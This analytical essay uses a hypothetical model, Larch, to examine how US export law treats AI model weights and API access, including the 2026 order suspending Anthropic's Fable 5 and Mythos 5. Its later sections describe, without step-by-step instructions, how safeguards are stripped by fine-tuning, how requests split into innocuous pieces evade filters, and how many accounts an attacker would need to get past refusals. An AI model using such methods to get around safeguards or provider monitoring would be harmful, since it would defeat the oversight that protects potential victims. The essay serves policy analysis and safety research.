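A laboratory that plans to post its weights later may also be able to use the fifth example in § 734.7. It covers material sent to researchers conducting fundamental research, which broadly means research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The material can be a dataset, an algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge", and the sender must intend to make it public if it is accepted for publication or presentation. Nobody has settled whether weights are a representation of knowledge. Even if they are, a laboratory that plans to keep its weights private cannot use this example.

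It is harder to say whether Larch's weights are "published" if an intruder steals them and posts them on a public website. During the 2016 consultation, a commenter pointed out that the definition did not seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed, and replied only that other laws and regulations deal with such cases.

This gap does not help the intruder. Under the same rule, a person who breaks into a database and transfers controlled technology needs the same authorisation as an exporter would, and the unwitting victim is not responsible. It is less clear whether the EAR covers people who download the files afterwards. Read literally, the weights meet the definition, because they are available to the public and nothing on the website stops people from passing them on. On that reading, the theft would also free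 Harrow's own copy from the EAR, because the definition applies to technology and software rather than to particular copies. An official who wanted to avoid that result might argue that Harrow's trade-secret rights restrict dissemination, since BIS has ruled out only copyright and property in the physical medium as restrictions. The text supports the literal reading better, but BIS has not adopted either reading.

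Finally, suppose Harrow sells a pocket translator in ordinary shops. It contains a chip with a small version of Larch, encrypted so that only that chip can run it. The buyer physically holds these weights, can use them without contacting Harrow, and can sell the translator to someone else. This is much closer to publication than an API is.

The translator itself is a commodity, so it cannot be "published", and its legal status can differ from that of the software inside. When an exporter asked about a computer loaded with publicly available encryption software, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) answered that the computer kept its own classification. The status of the weights depends on two questions that the definition leaves open. The first is whether a file is "available" to people who can run it but cannot read or copy it. The second is whether a technical lock counts as a restriction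 on dissemination, or only a legal restriction does.

BIS's treatment of passwords and keys gives some reason to think a locked copy is not enough. Akin Gump's *BIS Changes EAR Regarding the Provision of Keys to Unlock Object Code* describes a company in Russia that lawfully received a program before sanctions began. Sending that company a key to the program now requires a licence if sending the program itself would. On that approach, a person with a locked file does not yet have everything the rules control. The translator's buyer is in a slightly better position, because the key is inside the chip and works whenever the device is on. But the buyer cannot take the key out, and can pass the weights on only by giving up the translator.

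## Whether using a model remotely counts as receiving it

An ordinary Larch customer, unlike the buyer of Harrow's translator, doesn't have even a locked copy of the weights. For years BIS advised cloud companies that such customers received nothing the EAR control. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting foreigners use two of its models. If using a model counts as receiving it, Harrow's claim that thirty million subscribers make Larch publicly available becomes harder to dismiss.

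### Exports and releases

Under section 734.13 of the EAR, a company exports an item by sending or taking it out of the United States. It also makes a "deemed export" if it releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If Harrow shows a controlled design to a Brazilian engineer in its Boston office, that counts as an export to Brazil.

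Under Section 734.15, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item and the inspection reveals controlled technology or source code, or when people exchange such technology or code in speech or writing. A release can occur without anyone handing over a file. For example, a foreign engineer who tours a factory and sees how a secret process works has received the technology, even if she takes nothing with her.

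This part of the law helps Commerce most, because under it a person can receive technology without getting a copy. But the inspection has to reveal the technology. According to the Harvard Law Review, when BIS revised these definitions in 2016, it explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release and that "theoretical or potential access" is not one either. A Larch customer sees only the model's response to her question.

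The deemed-export rule also doesn't cover object code. Harrow could give the Brazilian engineer in Boston the runnable version of a controlled program without making a deemed export, although sending the same program to Brazil would still be an export. So whether weights are technology or software matters here, though it didn't for the publication test. If they are technology, as BIS's 2025 list entry implied, letting a foreign employee in Boston work with them is a release. If they are more like object code, it may not be. According to Harvard Law Review, access to weights probably is a release of technology. Either way, Larch's customers don't have access to the weights.

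### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS applied these ideas to remote computing in three advisory opinions (official answers to exporters' questions), issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. It reasoned that a company that provides computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In the 2014 opinion, BIS reached the same conclusion for customers who use software only in the cloud.

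On this reasoning, when a customer in Toronto sends Larch a question, the chips, the program and the weights stay on Harrow's premises in Virginia, and Harrow exports at most the answer. If the answer contains controlled technical information, Harrow may need a licence to export it, just as it would if one of its engineers emailed the same information to the customer.

According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on the three opinions, and BIS still had them on its website when Commerce wrote to Anthropic. The opinions are interpretations, which an agency can change, but US courts generally expect an agency that abandons settled advice to acknowledge the change and give reasons.

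Commerce could also argue that the opinions fit AI models poorly. Someone who rents computing time usually brings her own problem and method, and the provider contributes only the machine, whereas Larch may supply know-how that the customer lacks. This difference is a reason to worry about what the answers contain, but it does not show that the customer has received the model.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

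Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Three days later, it received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell a single company that certain transactions now need a licence. They take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a regulation. BIS had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

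Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the letter as an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. The next day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent the letter.

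The two sides disagreed about the reason for it. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Rozenshtein relays the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior AI official. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which rival models could also find.

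Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter about Mythos 5. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but did not mention Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

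This made Legion's suit less likely to settle whether Commerce had been right, because US courts generally decline to rule on orders that no longer have any effect.

The first letter can be read more narrowly than Anthropic read it. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter required a licence for "sending or taking" the models out of the country and for "release of the model" to foreign nationals. If a customer who uses the model remotely never receives it, those words restrict only what Anthropic does with the weights, and the company could have kept both services running. But the second letter is strong evidence against this reading, because partners would not have needed an exemption to use Mythos 5 if the first letter had never restricted its use.

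### The two legal grounds

Commerce relied partly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute that authorizes the EAR. Section 4817(b)(1) lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

One objection is that an AI model may not be "technology". In the statute, that word means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A missile design qualifies because engineers need it to build the missile. Commerce did not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos is necessary. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology mentions "models", but that wording dates to at least 1996 and was not about AI.

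Commerce has a good argument that the weights are the controlled technology, since nobody can run a model's software without them. But customers who use a model remotely don't receive its weights.

Commerce also cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR. This allows BIS to require a licence for any item subject to the EAR, even one not on the control list, if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that there was a factual basis for finding such a risk, given what was publicly known about the models' ability to mount cyberattacks.

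One objection is that the order reached too far. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Commerce also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Commerce might reply that users could easily evade a ban on Chinese users alone with a false location or a borrowed account. But smugglers can also divert chips through third countries, and Section 744.22 still names specific countries.

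Even if the models had been on the control list, BIS would have had to show that customers who used them had received them. The 2025 entry for weights, 4E091, never restricted APIs. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could set technical thresholds for dangerous models and list those models under 0Y521, a holding category. That would tell companies which models the government was worried about, but BIS would still have to show that a customer who uses one has received it.

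### Weights, outputs or any access

Rozenshtein separates three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and any access to the running model.

A control on weights fits export law best, because the weights are the technology. It would restrict Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary customers. Those employees include some of the researchers the company might need to fix the safeguards, which may be why Lutnick exempted them two weeks later.

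A control on outputs would affect some customers, and Commerce wouldn't have to argue that Anthropic had released the model. Suppose a foreign customer asks Fable for working code to break into a power company's computers. If the answer is information necessary to develop or use something the EAR cover, such as equipment for cyberattacks, Anthropic has released that information because the customer is reading it.

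This is the most convincing basis for controlling some use of an API, but it is narrow, because most answers contain no controlled technology and an answer that only repeats published information is outside the EAR. Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce did not mention individual outputs in its letter or say which controlled items they might help someone build. It adds that a ban on access restricts answers that do not exist yet, which looks like the "potential access" that BIS had said was not a release. To defend a blanket ban on this ground, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the controlled answers. Rozenshtein treats that as a factual question on which the two sides disagreed.

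Controlling all access to a model would give the government the most power, but the legal case for it is the weakest. It assumes that running a question through a model on someone else's server is an export of the model. Commerce might argue that access is equivalent to a release because customers can train a rival model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, which a skilled person can laboriously turn back into source code. The EAR still do not treat giving someone object code as a deemed export. The comparison helps rebut Commerce's argument for foreigners in the United States, but it is less useful for customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export.

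### If access reveals the model, it may reveal it to everyone

Only this last theory could support Anthropic's possible fallback, that wide access had already published the model. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. Using a model through an API reveals the model's technology to the user.
2. Anyone who wants to can use the model through the API.
3. Technology is published if anyone can obtain it and is free to pass it on.
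4. The model is therefore published, and the EAR do not cover it.

Commerce needed the first step to call access a release. The second was at least roughly true of Fable 5, which Anthropic described as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If the third step also holds, Fable was already public by 12 June, and Commerce wrote its letter three days too late. Commerce's theory would then work only for models that companies had restricted to a limited group.

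A difference between the two definitions strengthens this argument. A release requires that somebody actually learn something, whereas publication requires only that people could learn it. A thesis in a library, for example, is published even if nobody has borrowed it. So if one customer's use reveals Larch, Harrow's offer to let everyone else use it makes Larch available even to people who never subscribe.

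The government could reply that a release can be partial. If a visitor sees one stage of a ten-stage factory process, the factory has released only that stage to her. Perhaps a Larch customer likewise learns something controlled about the model without learning all of it. In that case, open access would publish only that part, and the government could keep controlling the rest, including the weights.

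This reply supports controlling the weights but not banning access. To justify a ban, Commerce would have to identify what part of the technology a foreign customer learns by using the model. Any other customer could learn the same thing by subscribing and asking the same questions. If customers are also free to repeat what they learn, the part that Commerce wants to control is already public.

The government's better reply is that Harrow does not publish information by revealing it in confidence, however many people it tells. If Commerce says that access reveals how to build something like Larch, then Harrow's ban on training competing models restricts customers from passing on that knowledge.

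That breaks the symmetry, but it would make Larch's legal status depend on a clause in Harrow's contract. If Commerce is right about the first step, Harrow could take Larch out of the EAR by deleting the clause, even though the weights would not have moved and customers would receive the same answers as before. BIS could not object, because owners need no permission to publish. A government that wanted to control powerful models would hardly want companies to be able to end that control by editing their terms of service.

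The argument is risky for Harrow too, because Harrow has to concede the first step. If it then loses on the third step, it has been exporting controlled technology to every foreign subscriber. The table shows the possible outcomes if the government controls the export of Larch's weights.

| What using Larch reveals | If customers may freely pass on what they learn | If Harrow's terms restrict them |
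|---|---|---|
| The model's technology | Larch is published and leaves the EAR | Larch stays controlled, and Harrow may need a licence to serve each foreign customer |
| Only the answers | The weights stay controlled, but Harrow can usually serve customers without a licence | The same |

BIS's older advice puts Harrow in the bottom row, where it can sell Larch abroad but needs a licence to send the weights. That suits a company that makes its money from subscriptions, and Harrow would be risking it to try for the top left corner.

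The symmetry argument is therefore a good objection to Commerce's theory but a poor argument for Harrow's, because it gives no reason to believe the first step. Someone who rejects that step can say, consistently with both definitions, that API access neither releases a model nor publishes it.

### The November rule on remote access to chips

Five months after the Anthropic letter, BIS restricted remote use in a different way, by controlling the chips that make it possible. It announced an interim final rule on 15 November 2026, effective four days later. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it.

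The rule responds to a gap in the chip controls. Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew to meet the demand.

Under the new section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China, Russia and Iran.

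The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip that does 500 trillion such operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 500 × 16, or 16,000. A data centre would cross the threshold with its 751st such chip. National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 223 of its newer B300s.

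Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work among several sites, because BIS counts the combined capacity of linked data centres. Suppliers must also find out who a data centre's customers are. If the centre won't say, BIS presumes the supplier knows the computing is for a restricted company, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. Data centres that were already providing significant computing to these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

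### Whether the rule controls the chips or the service

On paper, BIS is controlling chips. The licence is for moving hardware, and the service matters because it determines which movements need one.

This becomes less convincing once the chips are installed. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has been serving local banks and then rents a thousand H100s to a Chinese company. The chips stay in the same racks, but BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer that needs its authorisation, even if the operator had no part in importing them. In practice, the operator is asking for permission to provide a service. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that the government now requires licences "based on services provided through the use of items". WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the authority for all of this,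 and notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

BIS's control of remote computing still depends heavily on whether the chips were exported. A Chinese company that rents a thousand H100s in Virginia gets the same computing as it would in Malaysia, but National Law Review notes that section 744.24 does not cover the Virginia rental, because nobody has exported those chips. If BIS were controlling the service itself, the data centre's location would make little difference.

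BIS also claims to have restricted some of these arrangements since 2023. An older rule, section 744.23(a)(3), requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says the phrase has always covered a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing. Many companies had read the rule differently, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements "contestable".

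Whether or not BIS's reading is historically accurate, it doesn't imply that remote users receive the chips. A supplier can send a chip to Malaysia for the benefit of a Chinese company that never receives it, much as someone can buy a house for a relative to live in without giving the relative the house. BIS considered what reached the user in its advisory opinions, but under the November rule it considers whose needs the hardware serves. So even this rule doesn't help Harrow show that people receive whatever they use remotely.

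### Whether it reaches model APIs

Section 744.24 does not apply to Larch while it runs on servers in Virginia. But suppose Harrow rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to give its Asian customers faster answers, and some of those customers are Chinese companies.

According to BIS's preamble, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a supplier may also need a licence if the data centre rents computing to an unrestricted customer that is training "SI models" for a restricted company or "providing SI models to a D:5 company". SI stands for super intelligence, the rule's name for AI. Harrow is the unrestricted customer here, so the answer depends on whether selling a Chinese company API access to Larch counts as "providing" Larch to that company.

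The phrase could refer only to handing over a finished model. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) paraphrases it as supplying models for an end user, which is ambiguous in the same way. But people in the cloud business often say that a company provides a model when it sells access to one. This broader meaning also fits BIS's aim of keeping restricted companies from benefiting from the chips. BIS also exempted systems that only recommend products or content, but not anything that generates new content, so a chatbot such as Larch would not qualify for the exemption.

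If the rule covers APIs, the method of counting matters. If 5 per cent of the work on Harrow's Malaysian servers came from Chinese companies, that would be equivalent to 100 chips, or about 1.6 million TPP, well below the threshold. But if BIS counted everything Harrow rents, because Harrow is providing Larch to those companies, the total would be about 31.7 million TPP and the supplier would need a licence. WilmerHale describes the count as covering the access that restricted companies receive, which supports the smaller figure. On that view, selling a few subscriptions to Chinese companies would not trigger the rule, but a large service built for them could.

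Harrow's supplier or the data centre might have to apply for a licence, but it would still be for the chips, not for exporting Larch.

National Law Review (2026) reports that the same rule removed 4E091, the control-list entry for model weights. The control Harrow wanted the government to lift is therefore gone, for reasons unrelated to how many people use Larch. Publication still matters because technology that is not on the list can remain subject to the EAR, and BIS can use a letter like Anthropic's to require a licence for it. BIS would lose that option if the weights were published.

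### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS the authority that Commerce claimed in June. The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA so that BIS could regulate foreigners' remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. WilmerHale reported that it had not become law as of 18 November. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time this Congress ends in January 2027.

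Mayer Brown infers from the bill that legislators thought BIS did not yet have this authority. The bill alone is modest evidence that BIS lacked it, because Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubt, and a vote in one chamber doesn't settle what an older statute means. BIS's own push for the bill is stronger evidence, since the agency was apparently acting, according to WilmerHale, on the premise that it needed a change in the law.

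The Act would also make the symmetry argument largely irrelevant. At present, Commerce can restrict use of a model only if that use fits the terms "export" and "release", so a company can reply that the public has received the model too. Under the Act, BIS could restrict remote access without claiming that anyone had received the model. It could require Harrow to get a licence before serving certain foreign customers and still treat Larch's weights as unpublished, despite Harrow's thirty million subscribers.

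## What a holder of weights can do that an API customer cannot

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control the use of a model separately from its weights. How sensible that is depends on how much more a person can do with the weights than with API access. An engineer who has downloaded a model can keep it, run it unobserved, retrain it, remove its safeguards, inspect its internals and pass it on, and nobody can revoke her access. Harrow can prevent or limit all of this for its subscribers, though some of its controls are weaker than they look.

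### Release and practical access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the ways of releasing a model on a scale with six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the model;
- staged, where the developer releases it in steps, as OpenAI did over nine months with GPT-2;
- hosted, where people use it through a simple interface such as a web page;
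- API access, where customers can build on it and sometimes fine-tune it;
- downloadable, where people can get the weights but perhaps not the training data;
- fully open, where they can get every component.

Larch is hosted and available through an API, so Harrow can still monitor its users and cut them off. A developer can vet people before letting them download a model, but Solaiman calls this unreliable because approved users can send the files to others. Releasing a model in stages can also fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

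The scale shows how much control a developer has given up, not how many people can use the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes between releasing a model and making it accessible. Besides a release, people need hardware, money, software they can operate, and a model that is useful to them, for example because it works in their own language.

These needs can make an open-weight model harder to use than a closed one. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in early 2025 took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, even for a version with less precise weights. The same model cost $16 per million tokens (word fragments) of output through an API. A customer could have bought 12.5 billion output tokens for the price of the chips, ignoring the smaller charge for input, and few people need that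 many.

An API can spread a capability to more people than a download does, including people who would misuse it. People can use the model through a web page without having to run it themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because those models take so much computing power and skill to run and retrain.

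Hardware is a smaller obstacle than the price of chips suggests, though. People can rent servers by the hour, smaller models run on a personal computer, and anyone who has the weights can set up a website where others can use the model.

### Keeping the model and being cut off

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, because anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* makes this comparison and reports that gpt-oss-120b was downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

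A provider can fix a hosted model for all its customers at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it.

Harrow's power to cut people off has limits. Someone whose account it closes may open another under a different name, or use an access key stolen from a paying customer. Harrow also can't take back answers it has already supplied. If Larch has written a working program for a customer, the program still works after the account closes. Closing an account prevents only future answers, so it hinders someone who needs continuing help more than someone who needed help once.

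A provider can change a model without notice, and a business that uses it through an API may find its product behaves differently the next day. Anthropic's customers lost all access to Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can keep using the version it tested.

If the hospital rents its servers, it still depends on the cloud company, which can close its account. But the hospital can move the weights to another company's machines, which a Larch subscriber can't do.

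### Running it unobserved

Because every request to Larch passes through Harrow's servers, Harrow can filter and record it. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI by default keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may include prompts and responses.

Records help because a single request may look harmless. Someone planning a cyberattack could ask for each piece of a program separately, and the filter might approve every piece. Anthropic said it requires 30 days of data retention with Fable 5 because its staff need the records to study and stop jailbreaks. It admitted that the policy had real drawbacks with customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the requirement covers business customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

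A provider often knows little about the people who use its model through another company's product. If a company builds a tutoring app on Larch, Harrow may see thousands of requests from one account and know nothing about the pupils who typed them.

Some providers also agree not to keep records. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company deletes eligible API customers' prompts and responses after processing them, and its staff can't review them. The safety systems that worked under this arrangement checked each interaction separately, but OpenAI acknowledged that some serious risks can be detected only by looking across several interactions. In August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to detect such patterns without retaining the content. OpenAI was still testing it with early customers, so its claims need outside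 confirmation.

Even without logging, an API would leave Harrow with control that it would not have over downloaded weights. Harrow could not review old conversations, but it could filter new ones and close accounts. It could also count how often the filter refused each customer without recording what the customer asked. With only the count, though, it would be harder to tell a persistent attacker from an innocent customer whose requests the filter kept wrongly blocking.

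The developer can do none of this with a downloaded model. This benefits the hospital, because patients' records never leave the building.

### Removing safeguards and retraining

Providers put filters around a hosted model and train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. A person who runs her own copy can leave out the filters. To remove the refusals, she has to change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, and researchers have spent several years trying to make that difficult.

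Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights each, five of which had defences against tampering. They modified each model using nine methods, trying 40 settings per method. They scored the altered models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests, and discarded any version whose score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by more than 10 per cent. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one modification. The limit on lost ability makes this result more worrying, because a model that has lost its refusals but also most of its ability is not much use to an attacker.

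Defences against harmful training can fail simply because the attacker keeps training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six defences on four models and continued the harmful training for three full passes through the data. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. One defence still kept harmfulness low on one of the models, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability. But an attacker with the weights can start again from a fresh copy as often as she likes.

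These experiments mostly measure whether a model is willing to answer, but a model that answers every question about weapons may still answer badly. OpenAI therefore also tested ability before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a worst-case test. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and played that role using OpenAI's own methods.

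The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting its performance. Then they tried to make it more dangerous. For biology, they trained it on specialist material and taught it to search the web more effectively. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles. They compared the results with open-weight models from other developers and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level.

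The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on tests by the non-profit SecureBio, and was generally slightly stronger than the other open-weight models. The hacking version never beat o3, and it failed every exercise in a simulated computer network unless the researchers gave it hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High level even after this training, and OpenAI released it.

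OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, so a better-prepared attacker might have got further. On the other hand, they did not retrain the rival models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. The result is also specific to a model from 2025. An attacker who removes a model's safeguards gains only what the model can do, plus whatever further training adds, so the same procedure could be far more dangerous with a stronger model.

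A developer can also try to leave the dangerous knowledge out from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some of them they removed documents that contained terms associated with biological threats, about 8 per cent of the main training set under their stricter filter. The filtered models kept their other abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of related text, whereas outside testers usually defeat defences added later within several hundred steps. (A step is one adjustment of the weights.)

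But the filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when given a document that contained the answer. Another defence reduced that problem, but none of the defences the researchers tried held up when a model was both retrained and given such documents.

OpenAI had less success with a milder form of filtering. It roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as you would expect from its general ability. This doesn't refute O'Brien and colleagues, because halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject, but it suggests that a developer can't assume filtering has worked.

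Filtering makes an attack harder mainly because the attacker has to find good training data. Running a few thousand more training steps takes little compute, but the material on biological threats that O'Brien and colleagues used for retraining came from a project whose datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker would need something similar, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

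Filtering would do little for Larch, because a model that finds software faults for engineers to fix needs much of the same knowledge as one that finds faults to exploit.

### When the API offers retraining

Many providers let customers fine-tune closed models. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private version on its own servers, and the customer uses that version through the API.

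*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that fine-tuning through an API undermines the case for restricting weights, because researchers have used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, as well as from the open-weight Llama 2. The provider can inspect the uploaded examples, but Hossain and colleagues note that an attacker can design harmful training data to pass those checks.

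Keeping weights secret does not by itself protect a model's refusals, as the essay says, but the essay goes too far in treating API access and possession of the weights as nearly the same. Harrow could test each retrained version before letting the customer use it, keep its filters running, delete the version if it misbehaved, or stop offering the service. Hossain and colleagues point out that whole classes of defence work only where someone controls the fine-tuning or can repair the model afterwards. A customer who can fine-tune Larch through the API may be able to alter its behaviour as thoroughly as someone who has the weights, but only until Harrow notices.

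### Inspecting the internals

An API customer sees the model's inputs and outputs, and sometimes the probabilities the model gave to different words. A person with the weights can also follow the calculation in between. She can see which internal signals appear when the model refuses a request, alter them, and see how the response changes.

Tse and colleagues say that some research on how models work and how to keep them safe requires access to a model's internals. This access also lets outsiders check a developer's claims, but it helps attackers too. For example, some of the modifications in the TamperBench study changed a model's internal signals without changing its weights.

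Outsiders can learn some things about a closed model. According to Solaiman, they worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by testing them through the API. Customers can also use distillation to imitate a model, and a provider can give selected researchers deeper access under supervision. But an ordinary subscriber can't examine the internal workings behind Larch's refusals, and has to look for weaknesses by trial and error while Harrow monitors the attempts.

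### Passing it on

Few people need to know how to retrain a model if somebody else has already done it. In a September 2026 survey, *Uncensored Open-weight Models (2026)* counted 12,360 Hugging Face repositories (project pages with files) associated with removing safeguards. Only 3,471 held original altered models. The rest held compressed copies, combinations of models, or datasets for removing safeguards. The survey also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used such a model, recommended one, or set one as the default.

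An AI model sorted the files and programs in these counts, so some of the counts are probably wrong. The counts show how one person's skill becomes available to others, but not how many people did anything harmful, since a novelist may want an unfiltered model too. The applications matter most here because they remove much of the technical difficulty that keeps people from using open weights.

Hosting sites could take such models down, but they seem to intervene rarely. *Consiglieres in the Shadow (2025)*, an earlier study, identified 11,598 altered models on Hugging Face, of which the site had flagged only 16.52 per cent as violating its content policy.

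Larch's subscribers can also share their access by lending a password, letting a friend watch the screen, or building an app that thousands of people use. But all of these uses go through Harrow, which can end them by closing one account.

### How much a filter holds back

The controls on Larch sometimes fail, so their value depends on how often. Suppose, using invented figures, that each request for a harmful answer has a 0.02 chance of passing Harrow's filter, regardless of earlier requests, and that Harrow closes an account after 20 refusals.

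On average, 2 requests pass for every 98 refused. If Harrow closes an account after 20 refusals, the attacker can expect about 0.41 answers from it (20 × 2 / 98), or about 41 from a hundred accounts.

If Harrow had published Larch's weights, an attacker who had removed the safeguards could make 1,000 requests and get 1,000 answers. To get 1,000 answers through the API, she would need about 2,450 accounts. At $20 each, they would cost $49,000, less than the chips for a large model. She would have more trouble finding 2,450 identities and payment cards that Harrow did not link to one another.

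| Chance of passing | Refusals before closure | Expected answers per account | Answers from 100 accounts | Accounts needed for 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20 | 0.02 | 2 | about 50,000 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 0.41 | 41 | 2,450 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 4.1 | 408 | 245 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 5 | 500 | 200 |
| 1/3 | 20 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.98 | 20 | 980 | 98,000 | about 1 |

With 100 accounts, the gap between an API customer and a holder of the weights closes when a third of harmful requests get through. It also closes if Harrow never shuts accounts, however good the filter is, because a patient attacker can keep asking. For example, at a pass rate of 0.02, 50,000 requests from one account would produce about 1,000 answers.

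The last row roughly describes what happens when someone finds a jailbreak that works on almost any request. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, it said that no tester had found such a jailbreak for the model, but that somebody probably would in time. The provider's remaining advantage is that it can notice the jailbreak and fix the filter, which would return the attacker to a higher row, whereas nobody can do this once the attacker has a copy of the weights.

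The gap is also much smaller for someone who needs only one answer. The chance of getting at least one answer before an account closes is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent, so the attacker would need about three accounts on average. A filter like Harrow's would barely slow down someone looking for one dangerous fact, though it would seriously hinder someone who wanted to use Larch for a large fraud with thousands of personalised messages.

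Harrow can't just make the rules stricter, because the filter also refuses some requests from innocent customers. If it wrongly refused one in every 500 ordinary requests, a busy customer would lose her account after about 10,000. The comparison also leaves out differences in how valuable the answers are. If the only model an attacker can download is much worse than Larch, 41 answers from Larch may be worth more to her than 1,000 from that model.

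### A sealed copy on the customer's servers

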